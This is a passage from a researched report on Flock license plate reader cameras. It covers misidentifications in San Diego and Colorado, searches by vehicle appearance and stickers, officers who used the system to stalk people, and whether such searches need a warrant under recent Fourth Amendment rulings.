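The only definite lookalike case on the Institute's list happened in San Diego on November 26, 2025. In *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man*, Marx and Hargrove (2026) reconstructed it for Times of San Diego from police reports and legal claims.

That afternoon, police answered a call about an attempted carjacking in the Golden Hill neighborhood. Ten minutes later, they tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo nearby. The driver fled on the wrong side of the road, got onto the freeway and reached 100 miles an hour before officers lost sight of the car near Little Italy. They never got a clear look at the plate, so they could describe the car only as a red Italian sports car with tinted windows.

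According to the Institute, the officers relied on Flock's vehicle signature technology. The system returned a photograph of a red Alfa Romeo in Old Town, five miles from Golden Hill. Detective Gary Gonzales, who had taken part in the chase, wrote that he recognized the car by its red paint and black tinted windows.

The camera took that photograph 23 seconds after officers tried to stop the other Alfa Romeo, which would have had to travel at nearly 800 miles an hour to be the car in the picture. Alex Coolman, an attorney for two of the men in the Old Town car, says the photograph was taken before the chase began. On either account, police should have known from the time and place stored with the photograph that they had the wrong car.

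An officer in Old Town spotted the car and watched its driver, 23-year-old Ariel Beltran, walk into a cigar lounge with Hugo Parra and Christian Lopez. The victim had described a Hispanic man in his 20s with a goatee and a gray hoodie. The officer thought one of the three matched, except that his hoodie was white. Police arrested all three and brought the victim to Old Town, where he identified Parra. He said he knew "because the jacket and the beard. The skin color."

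Police found no weapons in the car but took Beltran and Parra to jail. Beltran posted bail the next day. Parra, who was on probation, spent nearly a month in jail, according to Times of San Diego. 10News' *Two men sue the City of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that he couldn't afford bail and got out in mid-December, which would make his stay closer to three weeks. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, which included assault with a firearm.

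In April 2026 the two men filed claims against the city for $1.5 million each. The city denied the claims, and by the end of August the men had sued for false arrest and negligence, among other things. The police and the city attorney's office declined to comment, and neither news account includes a reply from Flock.

The victim's identification of Parra wasn't fully independent of the camera, because police had found the three men through the car before showing them to the victim, who recognized a jacket, a beard and a skin color. The car's rarity may have made things worse by leading officers to assume that there couldn't be two red Alfa Romeos on the road that afternoon. This is the same mistake as in the *Collins* case, where a rare description seemed to fit only one couple.

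A search by plate could have cleared the men. Police had the plate number once they had Beltran's car, and Coolman told 10News that entering it in Flock would have shown that Beltran drove straight from an apartment complex to the lounge. According to the men's claims, their route also passed several other Flock cameras. If Coolman is right, the officers never checked Beltran's guilt with a plate search, which is more precise than the search they used to find him.

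### The right car and the wrong conclusion

Flock's cameras correctly recorded Chrisanna Elser's truck in Bow Mar, a small Colorado suburb, on September 22, 2025, the day someone stole a package worth $25 or less from a doorstep there. They showed her green Rivian, an electric pickup, in town from 11:52 a.m. to 12:09 p.m. Five days later, Sgt. Jamie Milliman of the Columbine Valley police, who also cover Bow Mar, came to Elser's home in Denver with a summons. The Colorado Sun (2025) viewed her doorbell video of the visit, in which Milliman tells her the case is "a lock. One hundred percent."

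Milliman said he also had video of the thief, but he refused to show it to Elser. When she offered footage from her truck's cameras, he told her she could bring it to court. She had gone to a noon appointment with her tailor, more than a quarter mile from the theft. To prove it, she collected her phone's location history, the truck's GPS records and video, and surveillance images from the tailor's shop. On October 15 the police chief voided the summons and complimented her on the evidence.

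Body camera footage later showed Milliman yelling at Elser over the phone when she told him about her evidence, according to 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman*. The town promised to discipline Milliman but didn't specify how, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Officer who used Flock cameras to falsely accuse Denver woman of theft*.

More accurate software wouldn't have helped Elser. The mistake was to treat her presence in town as evidence that she was the thief, even though everyone else there at the time had the same opportunity. At Oakland's average of about 250 cars an hour, one camera would record about 70 in those 17 minutes. Bow Mar is probably much quieter, but even a tenth of that traffic would be about seven cars. The thief may not have come by car. Elser later saw the theft video online and said the person runs away without getting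 into a truck.

Milliman also brought up Elser's roughly 20 trips to the town in the previous month, which should have made him less suspicious of Elser. Someone who drives through a town most weekdays will often be there when a crime happens. A car that first appeared in town just before the theft would have been a better lead.

### Do traits reduce false matches?

Flock Safety presents its vehicle signatures as a remedy for false matches, saying that matching on a car's attributes and its plate's state reduces false positives "before they reach investigators". That is true if the software uses the car's appearance to check a plate match, but police get more false matches when they search by appearance alone.

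Suppose 10,000 cars pass a camera and the software misreads one plate as the number of a wanted white SUV. The system can compare the passing car's appearance with the description on the hot list. About one vehicle in ten is a white SUV, so this check reduces the average number of false alerts from 1 to about 0.1. The check rejects even more wrong cars if the wanted car is a red hatchback, because only 0.4 percent of cars fit that description under the illustrative shares used earlier. But an alert for any red hatchback, with no plate number, would go off 40 times for the same 10,000 cars.

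| What sets off the alert | False alerts, white SUV | False alerts, red hatchback |
|---|---|---|
| Plate match alone | 1 | 1 |
| Plate match, then a check of appearance | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Appearance alone | About 1,000 | About 40 |

The check works so well because a misread plate can belong to any kind of car, and most cars are neither white SUVs nor red hatchbacks.

A check can also reject the right car, as an extra search filter can. If the software identifies make, body type and color correctly 90 percent of the time each, requiring all three to match would suppress about 27 of every 100 correct alerts. Requiring any two would suppress only about three but let through more wrong cars.

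Stolen plates are a bigger problem for a strict check, because the system might suppress an alert that police want. A better design would send the alert with a warning that the car doesn't match the description. Lieberman describes a similar process, in which people compare the plate, state and image before they act. The check also needs a description of the car, so it can't help if the hot list entry contains only a plate number.

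#### A check that failed

Two stops in June 2026 show how this can go wrong. In one, Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes a car writer whom police detained in Minnesota while he was driving a Range Rover borrowed from its manufacturer. Its plate was 34 10 DTM. The stolen plate was 34 03 DTM, but the police report, and then Flock's system, listed it as 34 DTM, without the small digits in the middle. Four other cars with similar plates also set off alerts in Minnesota that week.

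A Flock representative told the writer that the software had worked correctly because it had searched for 34 DTM and found it. The representative said police want alerts on partial matches because part of a plate may be all they have. The company trains officers to compare the full plates themselves. This explanation seems to conflict with Flock's claim that partial plates are less likely to cause unnecessary hits.

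Checking the make probably wouldn't have helped, because many of the manufacturer's press cars have plates in this format. The police also made mistakes, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed*. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Office had entered the plate incorrectly and listed it as stolen when its owner had only reported it lost, and the officers in Minnesota didn't compare the plates before surrounding the car.

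Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) describes a Nebraska stop that kept another writer in a press vehicle at the roadside for 90 minutes in 98-degree heat. The officer tried the vehicle identification number, which should have settled the matter, but the police database couldn't verify it for a manufacturer-owned car.

### When a description helps

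Flock's most prominent example of success is the December 2025 shooting at Brown University in Rhode Island. The company credits its plate readers with helping to identify the suspect "with limited information", but it doesn't explain what police knew about the car or how many wrong cars they had to rule out. Flock is more specific about the kidnapping case, where it names the traits that helped. Police around Denver also credit Flock with helping to solve a drive-by shooting and break up a stolen vehicle ring, according to CBS News' *Flock cameras lead Colorado police to wrong suspect*, though those searches may have started with a plate.

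These cases make it plausible that searches by appearance sometimes solve serious crimes, but they don't show how often. To find out, a police department would have to record the result of every search by appearance, including those that produced no useful lead or led to an innocent driver.

Even a search with many false matches can be worth running. An officer can look through 40 photographs of red hatchbacks in a few minutes, and most of the drivers will never know their cars were checked. The San Diego police lost sight of the carjacker's car near Little Italy. They might have found the real carjacker by searching photographs that nearby cameras took in the minutes after the chase. If one camera had recorded a red Alfa Romeo, the photograph would probably have included the plate number they were missing.

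## Whether a record of a car is a record of its driver

In San Diego and Bow Mar, police used a photograph of a car to accuse a person. Flock writes in *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026) that its plate readers "focus on vehicles, not people." The company argues, roughly, that its cameras photograph vehicles on public roads, where anyone can see them, and that a plate, a color or a bike rack is a fact about a vehicle and not about a person. It concludes that the system doesn't identify or track people.

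The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reports that Flock has long said publicly that they "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". The article contrasts this claim with OS Investigate, Flock's tool for searching by movement.

To further support the argument, the company says its cameras don't use facial recognition or collect biometric data (body measurements that identify a person). It also says it permanently logs every search so that a department can catch an officer who misuses the system, as Thomas (2026) explains on the company's blog in *Understanding Flock’s Testing and Development Program*.

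Flock's claim about faces seems to be correct. Even Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*, which is scathing about the company, calls its denial "technically true". But police rarely need a driver's face when they have a plate number and can look it up in the state's registration records.

### What the cameras see

Plate readers photograph only what is in public view, but Stanley (2025), in *Flock’s Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, objects to the accumulation of these records. He asks readers to imagine a police officer on every block, writing detailed notes whenever they drive or walk past. Each officer would see only what a neighbor could see, but a neighbor couldn't combine the notes from every block.

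The phrase "vehicles, not people" is accurate only for some of Flock's cameras. In its explanation, the company defines a "Flock camera" as a plate reader, but it also sells video cameras, called Condor, and police can search their footage for people. Flock advertises FreeForm, its plain-language search, with the example "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". Thomas says that plate readers "never allow People FreeForm".

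The two kinds of camera are also becoming more alike. In August 2025, Stanley reported that Flock would soon let police request live feeds or 15-second clips from its plate readers, which had previously supplied only still photographs.

### From the car to the driver

A typical car has one regular driver, or perhaps two. Suppose a woman makes 19 of every 20 trips in her car and her brother makes the other. A single read then has a 95 percent chance of showing where she was. A month of reads will show when she leaves for work and which nights she spends somewhere else, with her brother's few trips mixed in.

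Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, has said that plates "are required specifically to correlate to ownership of that vehicle". *Flock-Powered Police Chiefs Stalking Women Shows Why Warrants Are Needed* cites this remark to dispute the company's claim that it doesn't track people. The remark doesn't show that the cameras themselves identify a car's owner, but they don't need to, because the plate can be used to find the owner.

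Flock's success stories also depend on the connection between a car and its driver. In an April 2026 talk, chief executive Garrett Langley described how police used Flock to stop the abductor of a girl in Tennessee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation. A car's location could help the police only because it told them something about where the abductor was. Flock should therefore acknowledge this connection when it discusses privacy, too.

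A record of a car can expose its driver's routine, but the company has a point that it doesn't prove what the driver did. People who use these records sometimes forget this, which can lead to a false accusation. Chrisanna Elser and her truck were both in Bow Mar when the package disappeared, but she was at the tailor's. One Pennsylvania officer wrote "Plate readers dont lie" to his wife when he accused her of lying and sent her a screenshot of her plate in a rival company's search results.

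A car's signature is less personal than its plate number. "Gray Camry" reveals almost nothing about any particular driver. The record becomes personal when the photograph also shows the plate or a bumper sticker expressing the owner's opinion.

### Stickers as expression

Drivers choose to display a candidate's sticker, a religious symbol or a union decal, while most don't choose their plate number. In 2022, Stanley warned of searches by political opinion. A filter for bumper stickers is a crude tool for such searches, but FreeForm is much more effective because the officer can describe what the sticker shows.

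The clearest evidence that such searches work comes from Dunwoody, Georgia. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* examined police audit logs and found that an account called Flock Intelligence ran 606 searches between August and December 2025, more than 80 percent of them using FreeForm. The logs also show how Flock's moderation software responded to each search phrase.

| Search phrase | Software's response |
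|---|---|
| "red honda accord with a trump bumper sticker" | Warning, but the search went through |
| "a SUV with a yellow don't tread on me flag" | Warning, but the search went through |
| "vehicle with a Dallas Cowboys star sticker" | No warning |
| "car with two occupants" | Block |
| "crazy looking car" | Block |

The Flock Intelligence account, which is not a police department's, appears to belong to Flock, and its searches may well have been tests. Three weeks after the logs came out, Thomas explained that Flock has to try its rules on real examples, such as "Cross bumper sticker" and "Japanese flag". Many of the logged phrases look like that kind of test, because they put the same sticker on different cars or replace a politician's name with a football team's logo.

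Have I Been Flocked considers months of harmless testing unlikely, and points to repeated searches for armored trucks and for one model of black Mercedes. Those searches are harder to explain as testing, although an armored truck would suit a sales demonstration. Dunwoody's police can't check whether they were tests, because their copy of the log hides the operators' names and case numbers.

No journalist or advocacy group appears to have documented a police officer searching for cars by a political or religious sticker, though some reported searches come close. 404 Media reports that some police searches for people mention signs of political affiliation. The EFF found 19 agencies that logged dozens of searches connected with the "No Kings" protests of June and October 2025. It also found that more than 80 agencies had used terms for Romani people, many of them slurs, when giving a reason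 for a search. In the protest and Romani cases, officers were looking up plates rather than stickers, and the politics or ethnicity was in the reason they gave for the search.

#### Flock's rules for FreeForm

According to Thomas, searches for slurs, sexual innuendo or people's names return no results. A search that might touch on freedom of speech, religion or assembly brings up a warning that a superior will review the search if the officer goes ahead.

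A few lines later, however, Thomas writes that the software needs to "recognize, flag, and block" searches for stickers that show religion or nationality. Flock may treat religion more strictly than politics, which would fit a demonstration in Dunwoody where the software blocked a search for "Star of David". But the 2025 logs show only a warning for the search "a car with a british flag", while Thomas says a search for "Japanese flag" should return nothing. The company may have tightened the rules after the logged search, or the software may apply them unevenly.

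A block may not always be the better rule. If a witness to a hit-and-run remembers a Trump flag on the truck, the flag may be the best clue the police have. An officer who wanted a list of Trump supporters could type the same words, but would search every available camera for a week rather than a few cameras in the hour after the crash. A supervisor could quickly tell the two searches apart, so a warning followed by a review makes sense if somebody actually does the review.

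Rules about search terms also don't prevent searches by place and time. An officer can list the plates that passed a mosque around Friday prayers without searching for stickers.

### Police searches for people

In July 2026, 404 Media reported that police departments had used FreeForm "at least hundreds of times" to look for people instead of cars. One search was for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". These searches usually covered fewer cameras than a nationwide plate search, but some covered many hundreds.

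Some of the logged searches mentioned race. Jalopnik, which summarized the report, quotes one that began "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair". Flock denies that anyone can search for attributes such as race, ethnicity, religion or nationality. WIRED's later reconstruction of the software found a block on terms for race, so the searches may date from before the block, or the block may have missed them. The software can't simply ban "white" and "black", because they are the most common colors for cars and clothes. It has to distinguish a search for a white woman from a search for a white T-shirt.

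The count of police searches may be slightly too high. In *The Platform*, van Pelt attributes to a Flock employee two of the searches that 404 Media quotes, one for a person on a skateboard and one for a person in an orange vest. This doesn't explain the hundreds of other searches, but it shows that a company's tests can easily be mistaken for police searches in these logs.

A description of clothing can be useful for an hour or two after a robbery, but police also use the cameras for much vaguer purposes. Corvin's *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (2026) reports on 1,200 log entries in which police gave loitering as their reason for pulling footage of people in cars and on foot.

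Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the people search feature "a classic bait-and-switch", because towns bought the system to find stolen cars and missing children. That is a little unfair to Flock, which advertises people searches openly, but it is a reasonable complaint from residents whose council told them that the cameras record only vehicles.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

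The strongest evidence against the claim of "vehicles, not people" is that police officers have used the cameras to follow people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Kansas police chief was fired after allegedly using Flock to track his ex and sneaking up on her while she was with another man.

A Washington Post investigation published in August 2026 found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet.

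Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the license plates of his ex-girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times. He kept texting Bakely about where she had been, sometimes within minutes. She searched her home for hidden cameras and had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. Steffman was arrested in November 2025 and died before trial.

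Other officers wanted more specific facts. A Wisconsin officer used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic, according to an affidavit. A Kansas lieutenant described to his ex-wife the day care center whose location she had hidden from him. He pleaded guilty to stalking and computer crime. These officers all used records of cars to learn about people. Some of the women realized that the tracking depended on which car they drove, and started driving relatives' cars.

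#### How common it is

Flock has about 140,000 active users, so 46 cases is roughly one for every 3,000 users. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of the company's investors, calls the number of cases "infinitesimally small" and the issue "truly a nonissue".

Most misuse of the system almost certainly goes uncounted, because cases keep turning up when departments check their logs. In April 2026, Flock introduced an optional feature that scans officers' searches for suspicious patterns. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the feature flagged their searches, but only about one agency in four had turned it on by August. In Mooresville, North Carolina, an audit led to the arrest of an officer who had allegedly used the system 31 times to track her boyfriend's ex-wife (Shapiro, 2026, *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras*).

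By September, the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 197 incidents, dozens of them from July and August. Not all of them involve stalking, since the list also includes camera errors and officers who looked up their own cars. The most extreme entry concerns an officer in Lufkin, Texas, accused of running more than 10,000 searches on an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances. Anyone reviewing the logs should have noticed those searches much earlier.

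#### What the logs can do

Flock's audit logs supplied the evidence against Steffman, and Langley takes this as a sign that the safeguards work. But Steffman's searches went on for about 13 months, and Bakely learned of them because he told her. She discovered their extent only when she looked up her plate on Have I Been Flocked.

The logs also depend on officers to enter accurate reasons for their searches. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that 85 percent of the local police's searches had a one-word reason and that less than 3 percent were linked to a criminal case. In records from a lawsuit in Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that one officer had repeatedly entered "la la la la" as the reason. The ACLU reports that one of Flock's filters for forbidden searches accepted "hehehe". Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of reasons, which prevents nonsense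 entries, but officers can still choose a false reason.

Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* shows that by November 2025 Flock had removed officers' names, plate numbers and search filters from the logs it shares between agencies. A town can still see that another department searched its cameras, but it can no longer see whose car the department was looking for.

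### What a search without a plate adds

Almost none of this misuse required a search by appearance. A man who wants to follow his ex-wife usually knows her plate number or can look it up, and the number is far more useful for finding her car than a description such as "blue Honda". The cases the Post describes in detail seem to have involved plate searches.

A search by appearance is more useful to an officer who doesn't yet know who the driver is. The Post's count includes officers who tracked women they wanted to meet, and a Florida deputy added an actress to a plate reader watch list after seeing her at a television shoot. An officer who sees a stranger's car can usually read the plate. But if he has only a dating profile photograph with the plate out of frame, or remembers only a green Bronco with a kayak rack, a search by appearance can supply the plate number. He can then look up a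 name and address in the registry. This would work much better for a distinctive car like that Bronco than for a common one like a gray Camry.

Searching by description could also make misuse harder to detect. Flock's scanning feature looks for repeated searches for the same vehicle, which is easy when the officer enters the same plate each time. An officer who varies the description of a car may not trigger it. The log would contain the descriptions but not the driver's plate, so a woman in Bakely's position could look up her plate number on Have I Been Flocked and find nothing.

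In honest police work, searching by a car's appearance differs from searching by plate mainly in how many other people it involves. A plate search normally returns one car's history, while a search for a red hatchback also returns the others that drove past. Most of those drivers lose very little when an officer glances at a picture of their car. They would have more to worry about if the officer searched for a sticker, because the search would select drivers for expressing the same opinion.

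Stanley told the Post that every search should require a criminal case number. Flock lets agencies turn on that requirement but doesn't impose it. The requirement would matter more for searches by appearance than for searches by plate. A supervisor can use the case number to compare the description, place and hour searched with what the witness reported. A supervisor who sees only a search for a truck with a flag on it can't tell whether there was a crime.

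## Whether police need a warrant to search for a car by its appearance

A supervisor can use a case number to check a search afterwards, but if police needed a warrant, a judge would have to check it first. Whether the US Constitution requires a warrant depends on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". To get a warrant, police must show a magistrate a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime and describe specifically what they want to search.

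### What counts as a search

Police generally need a warrant to look through Flock's database only if courts consider that a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, a legal term that doesn't cover everything people ordinarily call searching. Courts once asked mainly whether police had physically intruded on someone's property. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), they have also asked whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

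Courts have usually found that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. The Supreme Court held this in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), where officers used a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court reasoned that anyone can watch a car on a public road. It left open whether the same rule would apply to mass surveillance.

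The car's exterior gets no more protection than its route. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers Virginia held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the visible exterior of a car on public roads, which would include every attribute in a vehicle signature. An officer on a street corner can write down "red hatchback, roof rack" without a warrant. It is less clear whether police can record the same details with thousands of cameras and store them without one.

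### Why long-term tracking may differ

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a car and tracked it for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled against them because attaching the device was a trespass. That reasoning doesn't help drivers challenge a roadside camera, which never touches their car. But five justices also thought that tracking a car for that long invaded the driver's privacy, even on public roads.

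*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied that idea to phones. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to, which gave an average of 101 locations a day. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search. The records revealed private details of Carpenter's life, and police could get them cheaply and easily. They also let police trace the past movements of almost anyone, including people nobody had suspected at the time.

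Flock's database is just as cheap and easy to search, and it also lets police see where a car was recorded in the past. But it reveals less about a person's private life, because a plate reader records a car only when the car passes it.

### The Chatrie decision

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a search that began without a suspect. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, so police got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones in a particular area. They sent it to Google, whose Location History service recorded users' locations about every two minutes.

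Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. Police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the 150-meter radius. Police then got the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

On June 29, 2026, the Court held that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, which four other justices joined. Neil Gorsuch agreed that it was a search, but his reason was that the data was Chatrie's property. Three justices dissented.

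Kagan reasoned that Location History was even more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It could place a phone within about 20 meters and even show which floor of a building it was on. Users also treated it as a personal journal of where they had been.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that the Fourth Amendment applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The two-hour limit also did little to protect privacy, because police could choose any two hours from a record of everything.

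The decision never mentions plate readers, but its limits matter for them. The Court distinguished *Knotts* partly because the surveillance there was "confined to public roads", while a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices with its owner. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, and it kept the exception that lets police search without a warrant in an emergency.

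#### Flock's reading and its critics'

In *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology*, Goldsticker (2026), Flock's vice president for litigation, argues that *Chatrie* strengthens the legal case for plate readers because they record vehicles only at certain points on public roads. He highlights the Court's phrases "confined to public roads" and "public-movements-only technology".

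Flock is right that the Court treated public roads differently, but Goldsticker makes too much of the phrase "public-movements-only technology". It comes from a footnote rejecting the dissent's argument that the area around a credit union was public. The Court said drawing the circle there didn't turn Location History into such a technology. It didn't say police can use one without a warrant. The opinion also relies on the privacy reasoning in *Jones*, where police tracked a car on public roads.

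Critics emphasize what the Court said about databases. Michael Soyfer, an Institute for Justice attorney, told The Record that the justices considered everything the technology could do, not just what police did with it. EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* (2026) stresses that even short-term location surveillance can now be a search. WV MetroNews' commentary *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out that plate readers also let police reconstruct movements "at the click of a button", but acknowledges that plates are in plain view.

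### The Norfolk lawsuit

Soyfer also represents the plaintiffs in the best-known lawsuit over Flock's cameras. Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran in Norfolk, Virginia, and Crystal Arrington, a healthcare worker who often drives there, sued the city in October 2024. They asked a federal court to declare the city's warrantless use of 176 Flock cameras unconstitutional and order the city to stop it.

Flock cameras in the region recorded Schmidt's car at least 526 times between February 19 and July 2, 2025, or almost four times a day, according to *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). Norfolk's own cameras made 475 of those recordings. They also recorded Arrington 324 times, out of a regional total of 849.

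Schmidt and Arrington accept that police may take a single photograph of a passing car, but they object to collecting and storing so many photographs that police can work out people's habits. One of their experts simulated more than 15,000 trips in Norfolk and found that 79 percent passed at least one of the city's cameras. In 55 percent, the cameras recorded enough for someone to infer part of the route. Another expert used the camera data to infer when Schmidt went to the supermarket and how long Arrington stayed at her father's home.

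Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia let *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) go forward in February 2025 but ruled for the city on January 27, 2026. He held that the plaintiffs could challenge the collection and storage of their photographs, but not police searches of the database, because police had never looked up their plates outside the lawsuit.

On the main question, Davis found that Norfolk's cameras didn't capture "the whole" of anyone's movements. The city covers 66 square miles and had cameras in 75 clusters, which recorded each plaintiff's full plate only two or three times a day on average. In 2021, a federal appeals court had ruled against Baltimore's use of planes to record movements across the city. Davis compared Norfolk's system to laying a sheet of black paper with 75 holes in it over the aerial photographs from that case. Davis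 added that Norfolk's cameras weren't yet too intrusive but could become so.

The two or three sightings a day may be an undercount. The city's expert admitted discarding about half of the raw data because the plate was missing or incomplete. Officers can still find some of those reads by searching for the car's appearance. Davis assumed the count was low but saw no evidence that it was low enough to matter.

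The plaintiffs appealed in February. Soyfer and Frommer argue that Davis should not have required nearly complete tracking. They want the appeals court to ask what the data can reveal, how cheaply police can get it, and whether it lets them look into the past. The ACLU and the EFF filed a brief supporting the appeal. The Policing Project also filed one, and its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* also focuses on what the technology can do. The appeal was still pending in late November, when Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026) summarized new reporting on it.

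*Chatrie* was decided five months after Davis's ruling and could help either side. It weakens the idea that surveillance becomes a search only after police collect enough data, but its passage about public roads favors the city.

#### Courts now disagree about plate searches

When Davis ruled, almost every court to consider the question had held that police don't need a warrant to search plate reader records. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, disagreed. A deputy had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and got a month of records with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill barred the evidence. *Flock cameras score Fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, declined to follow Hill's ruling. Lewis reasoned that each read is only a snapshot of a car on a public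 road.

Higher courts may settle the disagreement. *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) describes a brief that the EFF and the ACLU filed in November in the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court. In September, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate* (Bilyk, 2026) reported that the federal appeals court in Chicago would soon consider the cameras in Illinois.

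### A plate's history and a search for red hatchbacks

Searching for every red hatchback near a crime scene within an hour is a reverse search, like the one in *Chatrie*, because the officer starts with a place and a time rather than a known car. When officers look up a known plate's history, they already have one car and want to find out where it has been, much as police did with Carpenter's phone.

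| | One plate's history | *Carpenter* | Red hatchbacks near a scene | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police start with | A known car | A known suspect | A place, an hour and a description | A place and an hour |
| Results cover | One car | One phone | Every recorded car that fits | Phones using Location History, 19 at first |
| Period | Up to 21 days in Norfolk | At least seven days | One hour | One hour, then two |
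| Places covered | Roads with cameras | Nearly everywhere | Roads with cameras | Nearly everywhere |
| Typical detail | Two or three reads a day in Norfolk | 101 locations a day | One or two reads per car | A location every two minutes |

A multi-geo search falls between the two, since it starts without a known car but links sightings of the same car at several places.

### The argument for a warrant

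Supporters of a warrant requirement could make this argument about the red hatchbacks:

1. People have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of where they have been, even if police look at only an hour or two.
2. A read is such a record, because it shows where a car was and usually leads to its driver.
3. By filtering stored reads for red hatchbacks, an officer learns who was near the scene, including people nobody suspected.
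4. The officer has therefore searched those drivers' records under the Fourth Amendment and generally needs a warrant.

The strongest objection to requiring a warrant is that each sighting was public. *Chatrie* supports a privacy claim for phone records but doesn't establish one for cars on public roads. Justice Gorsuch asked why an hour of digital tracking should invade a person's privacy if an officer could follow them for the same hour without a warrant. That question is even harder to answer for a car that a camera photographed only once.

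Supporters of a warrant requirement can reply that the car in *Jones* was also in public, but police there learned where one man had driven for 28 days, while the hatchback search may reveal only one sighting of each driver. Supporters therefore have to base their argument on what the whole database could reveal, as Soyfer does. *Chatrie* partly supports that argument, because under it whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". They would still have to show that Flock's records are complete enough to deserve similar protection, and Davis found that Norfolk's were not. The answer could change as police add cameras and share more data.

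The objection that an hour is too short is much weaker after *Chatrie*, where the first request also covered an hour. But the Court's reasoning relied on the police having access to a nearly complete record, so the strength of this objection depends largely on how much Flock's cameras capture.

Flock could also argue that police take nothing from a driver's account. Google users could view and edit their Location History, but most drivers never see the photographs of their cars, so Gorsuch's property argument would be hard to apply. However, the Court protected the phone company's tower records in Carpenter's case, even though he didn't keep them as a personal journal. Drivers also aren't anonymous just because they have no account. Google withheld names until the last step, while a Flock photograph usually shows the plate right away.

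Under current law, a court would probably not require a warrant to search one hour of records from a few cameras. The case for requiring a warrant is stronger when police want to see weeks of a known car's history, even though that search usually exposes fewer innocent drivers.

Police often follow a search by appearance with a plate lookup. In *Chatrie*, they similarly searched for phones near the credit union and then examined those phones' wider movements. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that this later stage was unconstitutional because officers, rather than a magistrate, chose whose movements to examine. A court could apply the same reasoning to Flock, allowing the appearance search but requiring a warrant for the car's travel history.

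Police might not find it hard to get a warrant to search camera records for a hatchback. If a witness saw the car leave a robbery, they could specify the cameras, hour, color and body type in their application. In a chase like the one in San Diego, they could probably search without a warrant under the emergency exception.

A search for cars with a certain political sticker near a rally would be a better test of the argument. Kagan warned that even two hours of location data could let police target a political rally or a gun show. The cars would still have been in public, but police would also learn who attended a political event.

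### Whether any court has ruled on an appearance-only search

No court appears to have decided whether police need a warrant to search plate reader records by appearance alone. The Oklahoma and Alabama rulings concerned searches for a known plate. Davis noted that Norfolk's officers can search by Vehicle Fingerprint without a plate number, but didn't rule on those searches because the plaintiffs couldn't challenge searches of the database.

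That part of the Norfolk ruling shows how poorly the usual test fits searches by appearance. Both sides agreed that police had never looked up the plaintiffs' plate numbers, but one of their cars could still have appeared in the results when an officer searched for a similar one. Norfolk's officers ran more than 230,000 searches before anyone at the department reviewed the logs in May 2025. A future plaintiff with a common car might show that searches by appearance regularly return photographs of it, but would need the search results as well as the plate numbers that officers typed.

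Criminal cases could also raise the question, but by the time of a trial police usually have the plate number and a travel history, which give the defense a stronger privacy argument. The San Diego men's lawsuit began with a search by appearance, but a court could decide its reported claims without ruling on whether that search needed a warrant.

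## Whether plate-reader laws cover searches without a plate

Until a court rules on searches by appearance alone, the main limits on them are state statutes and Flock's own policies. Many of the statutes regulate machines that read license plates. Whether such a law also applies to a search for a red hatchback depends on how it defines the camera systems and the data it regulates.

### How four states define a plate reader

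| State | Systems the law regulates | Data it covers | Storage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
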